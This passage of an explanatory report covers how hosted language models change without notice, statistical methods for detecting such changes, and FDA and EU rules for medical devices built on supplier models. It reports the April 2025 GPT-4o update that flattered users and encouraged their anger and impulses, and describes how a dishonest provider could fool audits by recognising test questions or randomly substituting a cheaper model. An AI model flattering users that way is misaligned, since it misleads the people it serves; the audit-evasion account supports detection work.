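Developers can also change a lot without changing the model's weights. They can edit the system prompt, as OpenAI did in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. They can *route* a conversation to a different model. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send conversations showing acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected the automatic mode or a model without extended reasoning. Developers can give the model less time to reason, or remove a tool, as OpenAI did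 in May 2026 when it removed an editing window called canvas from two ChatGPT models. They can also tighten their filters, so that questions that used to be answered are refused.

The company that runs a model may not be the one that trained it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and many *providers* then sell access to the same model. To cut costs, a provider can store each weight with fewer digits (*quantisation*), which slightly alters the model's calculations. The provider can also change its chips or the software that runs on them.

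Unannounced changes do not require bad intent. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) points out that a seller can set the quality of a hosted model with a setting the buyer cannot see.

### Snapshots, notice and retirement

How much stability a user gets depends mostly on how they reach the model. Software companies use an *API*, an interface through which their programs send requests. There they can usually choose a *snapshot*, a dated model version that the developer offers under a fixed name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A copy of OpenAI's API reference at Apidog recommends snapshots as the best way to get consistent behaviour. It also warns that the same prompt may work differently on a newer snapshot, and classes such differences as "backwards-compatible", meaning that OpenAI doesn't count them as breaking a customer's software. OpenAI explained in 2023 that it lets customers stay on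 an old version because a new one may be worse at some tasks even when most metrics have improved. (A user quotes the statement in a forum thread, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.)

Other API names are pointers that OpenAI moves to new versions. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company introduced the name chat-latest on 5 May 2026 for the model then in use in ChatGPT, and issued new versions on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. By mid-August, a test of chat-latest from early May was therefore three versions out of date. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products, so customers have little reason to complain about these changes.

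The system behind a model name can change even when OpenAI doesn't assign the name to a different model. In February 2026 the company changed the software that serves GPT-5.2, which made it about 40% faster, and stated that the weights were the same. In March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images and told customers that some results might improve. OpenAI announced both changes, and both were probably improvements. But anyone who had tested GPT-5.4 on medical images in early March had tested a slightly different system from the one in use after the fix.

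Snapshots also don't last. As of late 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. It allows exceptions for safety or compliance. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice, half the stated minimum for generally available models. It gave no reason in its published list.

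OpenAI will shut down the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after the date in its name. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A customer who had promptly started testing GPT-5.6 Sol may have had to decide whether to start again with GPT-6.1 Sol.

People who use the ChatGPT app get less protection. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from the app on 13 February, 15 days later. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. In May it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. The company also periodically adjusts its models' default thinking time. In May 2025, after one update went badly wrong, it promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models.

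### Two versions of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. GPT-4 also made more formatting mistakes in code and became less willing to answer sensitive questions, but it got better at knowledge questions that take several steps to answer.

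The result about primes attracted the most criticism. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the original test contained only prime numbers. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" would score 0%, although neither can tell primes from composites. A large fall in the score could therefore mean that GPT-4 had switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite". The test couldn't show whether this change in behaviour reflected a loss of ability.

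The scores of 84% for the March version of GPT-4 and 51% for the June version come from a later revision of the paper, which includes composite numbers in the test. If half the numbers are prime, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. That could explain the June score but not the March one, so the model seems to have done more than switch from one habitual answer to another. Chen and colleagues found evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which could have lowered its score if it stopped working through the problem when asked to.

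The critique still matters for anyone who compares two versions. A change in behaviour may cause problems for a hospital whose software depends on a particular style of answer, even if the model's abilities are intact. A better prompt may solve those problems but can't restore a lost ability.

OpenAI had labelled the two GPT-4 versions as different snapshots, so the comparison did not uncover an unannounced change. Nobody can repeat it through OpenAI's API any more, because the company shut down the March snapshot on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June one for shutdown on 23 October.

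### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

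OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The FDA asks device makers to assess planned changes together as well as separately because of this kind of problem.

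OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected users to find it fairly subtle. This was presumably an honest mistake, but it shows the limits of any promise to announce "important" changes, since a developer may not know which changes are important. OpenAI now also treats problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a release.

Monitoring after release can catch what testing misses. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated tools had flagged more content as problematic.

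### Three faults in serving Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Some suspected the company of lowering quality at busy times to save money. Anthropic denied this and, in its account reproduced in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), attributed the problems only to infrastructure bugs. The company runs Claude on hardware from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so the same model can work on one kind and fail on another.

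The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults. Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and an error in the compiled code for Google's chips made the system choose lower-quality answers more often than it should have.

The routing fault lasted longest, from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August, according to company dates quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Customers who bought access through other companies had to wait for the fix, which was complete on Google's Vertex AI on 16 September and on Amazon Bedrock on 18 September, as FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure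 Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* reports. For two weeks, then, customers using "Claude Sonnet 4" got slightly different services depending on where they bought it.

An evaluator could easily have missed these faults. A benchmark run in mid-August may look normal if a fault affects 16% of requests in its worst hour and far fewer at other times. A snapshot name wouldn't have helped either, because the faults were in the servers, not the weights.

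### Claude Code and ChatGPT in 2026

Users complained again in March 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium because users were waiting too long for answers. It explained the change in the product, but most users kept the new default, and many found the assistant less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
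- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between uses of a tool. Anthropic removed this instruction four days later.

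Anthropic's own tests didn't reveal these problems promptly. The deletion bug passed several code reviews and automated tests, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. Several weeks of testing the word limits showed no sign of harm. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it ran a broader set. It now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release changes that might make the model less capable.

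None of this affected the API. An evaluator who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through the API in early April would have got a result that was accurate for API customers but too favourable for people using the same model in Claude Code.

ChatGPT had a similar problem that winter. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February. For 25 days, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before, under the same model and setting names.

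### Comparing two samples of answers

Outsiders could look for changes like these by running a benchmark repeatedly, but this is expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A benchmark score can also miss an update whose gains and losses cancel out.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses the more general question of whether a service's answers have the same distribution as answers from a trusted reference, such as a model's published weights running on the tester's own computer. If the weights aren't public, a tester can use the service's earlier answers as the reference. This can show whether the service has changed since then, but not whether it was serving the right model in the first place.

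The tester first chooses a set of prompts. The main experiments used 25, each asking the model to continue a short extract from Wikipedia. The tester then collects about ten answers per prompt from each source, or 250 per source, at a temperature setting that leaves the answers random. A rule called a *kernel* is then used to score how similar two answers are. The best kernel in these experiments counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

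From these scores the tester estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between the two distributions. If $k$ is the kernel, $p$ and $p'$ are two answers from the reference, and $q$ and $q'$ are two from the service, the distance is the following combination of average similarities:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)].$$

Suppose the only prompt asks for a colour. The reference answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the service answers "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two service answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. The distance would be zero if both had the same probabilities.

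With real samples, chance alone usually makes the estimated distance differ from zero. The tester can therefore shuffle all the answers into two random groups, measure the distance between them, and repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

At this level and with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical modification about three times in four. The modifications were several kinds of quantisation and *watermarking*, in which a provider subtly biases the model's choice of words so that it can recognise the model's text later. The test was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It detected further training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the researchers trained the model on computer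 code and tested it on Wikipedia text, so training on one task had changed the answers on an unrelated one.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 *endpoints*, each one model at one provider. All served Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. The researchers used a stricter 1% significance level and counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven of the 31 endpoints (35%) met that criterion. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

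Some of the differences were large. One provider, Perplexity, failed every test, and on the Wikipedia task its version of a small Llama model differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed techniques that would alter the answers. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, a provider that passed every test, and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The researchers have published their code, so others can check the results.

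### Tracking token probabilities

Sampling text is an inefficient way to find small changes in a model. Suppose a model's probability of starting its answer with a particular word falls from 50% to 45%. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 1,600 from before the change and 1,600 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. But some services also report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually as logarithms, and a tester who has these can see the same change almost immediately.

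Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this idea. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the five to 20 likeliest tokens. These fluctuate a little even when nobody has changed the model, because of the rounding effects that Thinking Machines studied, so the monitor repeats the request and takes averages. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

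$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|.$$

The tester can again shuffle the data to find out how large $S$ would be by chance.

The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, using further training, random noise and the removal of some weights. They measured how often each method gave a higher value for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so a useless method would score 50%. Probability tracking scored 91.5%, repeated algebra questions 87.8% and model equality testing 67.0%. Chance could explain the gap between the first two. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with probability tracking, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions. Probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary further training, but all three methods performed poorly on a cheaper training technique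 that makes far smaller changes to the weights.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. A test at the 5% level would produce 438 false alarms per endpoint in a year of hourly checks, so they reported a change only if $S$ was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, which is a little under one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected models with public weights, where users might have expected the most stability. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. This is decent evidence that its snapshots are stable, but monitoring could also have found no changes if the true rate were about 0.4 per endpoint per year. Small changes may also have stayed below the detection threshold.

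Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, returned log probabilities. Companies can also make tracking more expensive by requiring longer replies. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The change may have been unrelated to monitoring.

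### Looking for a substituted model

A dishonest provider might charge for one model and run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how such a provider could avoid detection. The provider could recognise well-known test questions and use the advertised model only for those, or it could use the cheaper model for a random share of its answers.

Random substitution makes a change much harder to detect with a test based on distances. If the provider uses the cheaper model for a random share $\rho$ of its answers, the distance $D$ shrinks to $\rho^2 D$. With a share of 10%, only 1% of the distance remains, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many samples. The same calculation applies to accidental faults. A fault that affects 16% of requests, as Anthropic's did in the hour when it was most widespread, produces less than 3% of the distance it would produce if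 it affected all of them.

When the weights are public, a tester can use them to get more information from each answer. *DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the service and about 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks them all by how likely their tokens are under the local copy. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its answers keep landing near one end, the service is running a different model or running the same one differently.

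Honest providers can fail such tests too. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own temperature, system prompt and other settings, usually without documenting them, so a tester who compares a service with a single reference setup may mistake those choices for fraud. In July 2026, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tested an audit designed to ignore small differences in settings. The audit raised an alarm 78% of the time when the researchers replaced the model entirely, and 8% of the time when they changed the temperature slightly. It also raised an alarm 61% of the time when they kept the model but changed its reasoning effort between the lowest and highest levels.

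Someone looking for fraud would count that 61% as false alarms, but they may be the most useful alarms for an evaluator. A smaller change in effort was enough to make Claude Code users complain.

Two audits from autumn 2026 use other evidence. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy to the tools a model chooses when acting as an agent. Each prompt offers a short list of options, so the kernel only has to check whether two choices match. With enough samples, the test can detect any difference in the choices. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show, because outside auditors often can't control the prompts or see the company's logs.

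In principle, a provider could attach a cryptographic proof to each answer showing which model produced it. But according to Chauvin and colleagues, each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Another technique requires less computation, but it also needs the provider to cooperate.

### What an alarm leaves open

A detection shows only that the answers, or the probabilities behind them, have changed. Chauvin and colleagues' monitor can't tell whether a new model or a new graphics chip caused the change. At one endpoint, the probabilities had stayed the same and only the tokens' text had changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't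 share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters. A monitor that can detect one step of training will also detect many changes that no user would notice or care about. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their scores on a programming test, and found that distance explained about 39% of the variation in those differences. Part of the reason is that models can fail in different ways. Two versions of a Llama model both did very badly, one by writing incorrect code and the other by producing nonsense, so they were far apart in distance but close in accuracy.

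The opposite error, missing an important change, is more worrying. It can happen because a monitor tests only the prompts it sends and the service it sends them to. Sending the letter "x" would never have shown that ChatGPT sends people in distress to a different model. The deletion bug in Claude Code appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and no monitor of the API could have found it. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times. The company blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A test of the Grok API wouldn't necessarily have revealed any of them.

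Lightweight monitoring is therefore most useful for deciding when to run more extensive tests. If the probabilities jump, a hospital can rerun its own questions the next day and use a non-inferiority test to check whether the answers it relies on have become worse. To do that, it needs to have saved the old system's answers, because it may no longer be able to query that system.

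## Medical devices built on models that another company updates

A company that builds a medical device on a supplier's language model answers to the FDA for the whole device, including the model. If the model's answers get worse, the company therefore can't switch to another model as freely as a hospital using one could. Suppose a company sells a program that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them whether to go to hospital. The company wrote the app, the prompts and the safety filters, but it rents the language model from a developer. If the developer retrains the model, the company is selling a different device from the one the FDA reviewed, perhaps without knowing it.

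The FDA has started to consider such cases but hasn't decided how to treat them. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's web page for the paper, says it proposes no change in how the agency regulates these devices and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt the approaches discussed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, says formal policy could be months or years away. Before the FDA issued guidance on change control plans, it developed its policy on them through individual authorisations, and it may do the same here.

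### Testing the finished device

The FDA regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such, so it wants companies to test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed". This wording is quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared. A test of the model alone could miss faults caused by the company's own software. For example, the model's answers to a patient with chest pain might normally include advice to call an ambulance, but omit it if the company has prompted the model to give short, reassuring answers.

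Nobody can test every conversation such a device might have. Medical schools can't test doctors on every possible case either, so they use exams and supervised practice, and the FDA is considering something similar. A company would first run benchmarks in some of ten areas, chosen according to the device's intended use. The ten areas include recognising emergencies, calculating doses, staying within the intended use when a user tries to push the device beyond it, and answering consistently when a user rephrases a question. The company would set its methods and pass marks in advance.

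The second step, *clinical confirmation*, would test the device in more realistic conditions. The company might run it on past patients' data, or in a working clinic with its outputs hidden from staff. A prospective study would be the most demanding option, and not every device would need one. The FDA would expect more evidence the more independently a device acts and the more harm its errors could do. It puts advice on adjusting insulin near the high end of that scale, even if the device only gives information.

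Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on a blog about FDA law, points out a gap in this plan. Pass marks should come from the requirements a company sets when it designs a device, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for a device with variable outputs. This gap matters even more after an update, because the updated device's score of 90% means little if nobody can explain why 90% was the right pass mark for the original.

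### When the supplier changes the model

The premarket benchmark results could also serve as a baseline. After a change to the model, the prompts, the documents it uses or the filters, the company could rerun the benchmarks to check whether the device had become less safe or effective, as Hall Render describes. This resembles what the mammography company would do under its change control plan, and it needs the same statistical care with margins and reused test data.

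The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks can be contaminated, meaning that the model was trained on the questions. A supplier may have trained its new model on more recent text from the internet, including the benchmark and discussions of its answers. When the device company repeats the benchmark, the device's score would then rise even if its advice to patients had not improved. The company can reduce this risk by writing private questions, but it has to send them to the supplier's servers every time it runs the test, so it needs a contract that forbids the supplier from training on them.

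The other weakness is that benchmarks are only the first of the FDA's two steps. The agency says benchmarks may not fully establish how a device will perform in real use, so it is also considering clinical confirmation. A company that repeats only the benchmarks therefore has weaker evidence for the updated device than it had for the original.

The FDA hasn't decided who should approve such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from a record in the company's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A change control plan is one possible option in between, but a company can hardly list changes that its supplier hasn't planned or won't disclose. When a company retrains its own classifier, the FDA can review how it will collect data and train the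 new version. A company that uses another company's model has no training method to show, so its plan would have to rely almost entirely on the tests that the new version must pass.

Without a plan, the timing can be very tight. Suppose the symptom program uses one of the GPT-4o snapshots that OpenAI will shut down in January 2027, after 92 days' notice. Replacing the model could clearly affect the device's safety, so the company would probably need a new 510(k). Under the 90-day filing rule, it would have two days to choose a new model, adapt the prompts, test the device and write the application. If it took longer, patients would go without the program for a while. A company can avoid this by preparing a replacement well before the supplier announces a shutdown, but then it must pay to test a model it may never use.

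Suppliers announce when they will shut a model down, but they may update a model still in service without notice. In its paper, the FDA also asks the industry how companies should detect such updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics had already asked the agency in October 2024 whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough.

A nightly test seems worthwhile, but by the time it fails, patients may have used the changed device for a day. The company needs advance notice to test a new version before patients use it. The company could also run a model with published weights on its own computers. It would then control every update, but it would have to maintain the model itself and might have to accept a less capable one.

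### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after release. Companies might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics also sells help with such testing, so it has an interest in what the FDA decides. The argument is especially strong for devices built on another company's model, because a study of last year's version may say little about the one patients use today.

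But monitoring finds failures only after patients have encountered them, and it can miss rare ones. Suppose the symptom program has 50,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000, or about 50 a month. Clinicians who review 500 random conversations have a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous advice. They would do better to concentrate on conversations about chest pain, breathing trouble and other symptoms where a mistake could kill someone. Even then, the company may not learn what happened to a patient whom the program told to stay at home.

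The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring, and recognises that somebody would have to evaluate those agents too. If an agent runs on the same supplier's model as the device, one update could make the device worse and the agent less likely to detect the problem. A company that uses a monitoring agent should at least choose a different model for it and update the two models at different times.

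Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade. The agency has suggested in guidance on other devices that data collected after release could settle some questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to act on this. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. The current quality rules require a company to verify a released device again when it changes the design, so they fit poorly with a device that can change without any decision by its maker.

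### Why a model developer would file a master file

Device makers often know little about how a supplier trained and tested its model. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary *foundation model device master file*, in which the supplier would give the agency confidential details about the model. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application, and FDA reviewers could then read it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to an arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell drug makers exactly what is in them, but the FDA needs to know before it can assess a drug that uses them.

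According to Innolitics, the FDA would like a file to include the model's architecture, training data origin, known failures in healthcare, benchmark results by patient group, guardrails and whether audit logs are available. The agency would also like "update notification commitments", which matter most here. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

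The FDA acknowledges that model developers have limited incentive to disclose all this, and asks what would make the files useful. A developer may attract more device makers by filing if the file makes it easier for them to get their devices cleared. Filing once is also less work than answering the same questions from every customer, and it lets the developer share its secrets with the FDA instead of dozens of companies.

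These benefits seem modest for the largest developers, who have many other customers. A promise to give notice would also limit how quickly they could update a model, even to fix a safety problem. A developer might therefore prefer to file for one version that it keeps stable for device makers, perhaps at a higher price, and go on changing its other models freely. The FDA would also accept files from platform providers, the companies that host models for others. Some of these companies may have more to gain, since they could offer stable hosting as a service.

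A model developer's promise to notify device makers only of "significant" updates might not have covered the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A stricter promise would cover every change to the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the serving software, and would require the developer to keep the old version available long enough for device makers to test the new one.

Even if the file is complete, the device maker may not see it, because the supplier can authorise the FDA to read it without sharing it with the device maker. The FDA might therefore know that a model handles children's doses badly while the company responsible for the device does not. The FDA could refuse clearance or ask for more tests, but the company could design around the problem much more easily if the supplier told it directly.

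### What device makers, doctors and patients want

The FDA asked everyone involved for advice during a comment period that closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society for regulatory professionals, counts more than 500 comments with competing views.

Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies, not doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. These groups argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports innovation.

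*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) presents the views of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, health systems and developers of foundation models. The Chamber supports judging risk by a device's independence and the consequences of its errors, but doesn't want this to become a new classification system. It also objects to treating devices as riskier simply because patients use them. It wants companies to test the particular tasks a device is meant to perform, rather than general "competency". Testing each task would also help after an update, since an average score can hide a decline in one task.

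Patient advocates have pushed for wider oversight. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive in September that he wanted more scrutiny of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. MedTech Dive found a similar division in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

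Moving responsibility from doctors to companies leaves open whether the device maker or the model's supplier should hold it. The device maker chooses the model, decides what the device is for and can withdraw the device, so it makes sense for the FDA to hold that company responsible for the finished product. A patient who receives bad advice shouldn't have to find out whether it came from the prompt or the weights. But only the supplier knows what it has changed in the model and when. A sensible division would make the supplier responsible for giving notice of changes and keeping old versions available, and the device maker responsible for testing each new version and deciding whether to use it.

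Device makers currently have to get these promises by contract, and small companies may have little bargaining power. UpDoc, which makes a diabetes app, had raised $18 million by June 2026. A company of that size can't easily get a large model developer to agree to six months' notice of every update.

### How UpDoc limits what a language model can change

UpDoc has dealt with part of the problem through the design of its device, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025. The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor first sets a treatment plan for each patient, which specifies the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, target blood glucose range and rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing them in, speaking to the app or chatting with it.

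According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the software computes insulin instructions from the doctor's settings. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, describes the dosing logic as a fixed algorithm and the language model as the part used for conversation. The model therefore doesn't determine the insulin dose. Unless the doctor sets a different limit, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that isn't in the treatment plan, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

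It isn't entirely clear whether the FDA regards this as a generative AI device. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. But in September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The FDA's decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. Perhaps the agency doesn't count a device as generative if the model only collects information and passes on instructions. When UpDoc made its announcement, Innolitics was also unsure whether it referred to the December clearance (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026).

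The fixed algorithm prevents the model from inventing a dose, but an update to the model could still affect doses through the information it collects. Suppose a patient whose target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL reports a morning reading of 118. If the model records 180, the algorithm will treat a normal reading as a high one. If this happened often enough to raise the average, the app might increase a dose of 20 units to 24. Because the 20% limit applies to each increase rather than to the total, the dose would reach almost 35 units if the error continued through three such increases, unless the doctor had set a lower maximum.

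A missed symptom could be worse. If a patient mentions feeling shaky, which can be a sign of low blood glucose, and the model doesn't record it, nothing triggers the app to lock. UpDoc can reduce these risks by asking patients to confirm what the model recorded. Patients can also connect a glucose meter, which sends readings directly so the model doesn't have to interpret them.

UpDoc did no clinical testing for the clearance. It tested the software, its security and whether patients and doctors could use it safely. Innolitics traces the product to a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice system for adjusting insulin. That trial ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it can't show how accurately a newer model records what patients report.

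The FDA also cleared a change control plan with the device. Under the plan, UpDoc may adjust certain default settings, add new insulin products, add dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, change the interface, and accept data from new sources. The FDA's summary refers to six categories but lists only these five. After each change, the software must pass every test, retain the "deterministic insulin dosing logic," and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged.

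None of the five categories covers an update to a language model, so the default rule would apply if a supplier changed the model. UpDoc could argue that the dosing algorithm hadn't changed, but this would be a weak argument if the new model recorded more readings incorrectly. According to Innolitics, the public documents also don't identify the model or its version, so a doctor who read about an update to GPT-4 or Gemini couldn't tell whether it affected UpDoc's patients.

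The plan lets UpDoc add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin as improvements to the interface. A translator can check all of a fixed menu, but a language model that understands spoken English well may make more mistakes in Mandarin. Even if the model passed 300 out of 300 test conversations, its error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, if 10,000 patients each reported one reading a day, 100 readings a day would be wrong.

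UpDoc's design is still a good way to limit the effect of a supplier's updates, because the company can test the dosing algorithm thoroughly and keep it fixed while the model around it changes. This works because doctors can write down rules for adjusting insulin. The symptom program has no such rules behind its language model, because it relies on the model itself to judge whether a patient needs a hospital.

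## Rules that require new evaluation when a general-purpose model changes

European law has separate rules for a product such as the symptom program and for the language model inside it. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the company that sells a *high-risk AI system* must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification". High-risk systems include medical devices that need outside certification and programs that rank job applicants. The developer of the underlying model has other duties, and a voluntary code spells out most of them. American states and the developers themselves have also written rules on when a changed model needs new tests.

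### Changes fixed in advance under the AI Act

The seller of a high-risk system, which the Act calls its *provider*, must first complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, but makes an exception that is the closest thing in the Act to a predetermined change control plan.

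The exception covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". A change to such a system or its performance isn't a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the initial assessment must have covered the change, and describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation.

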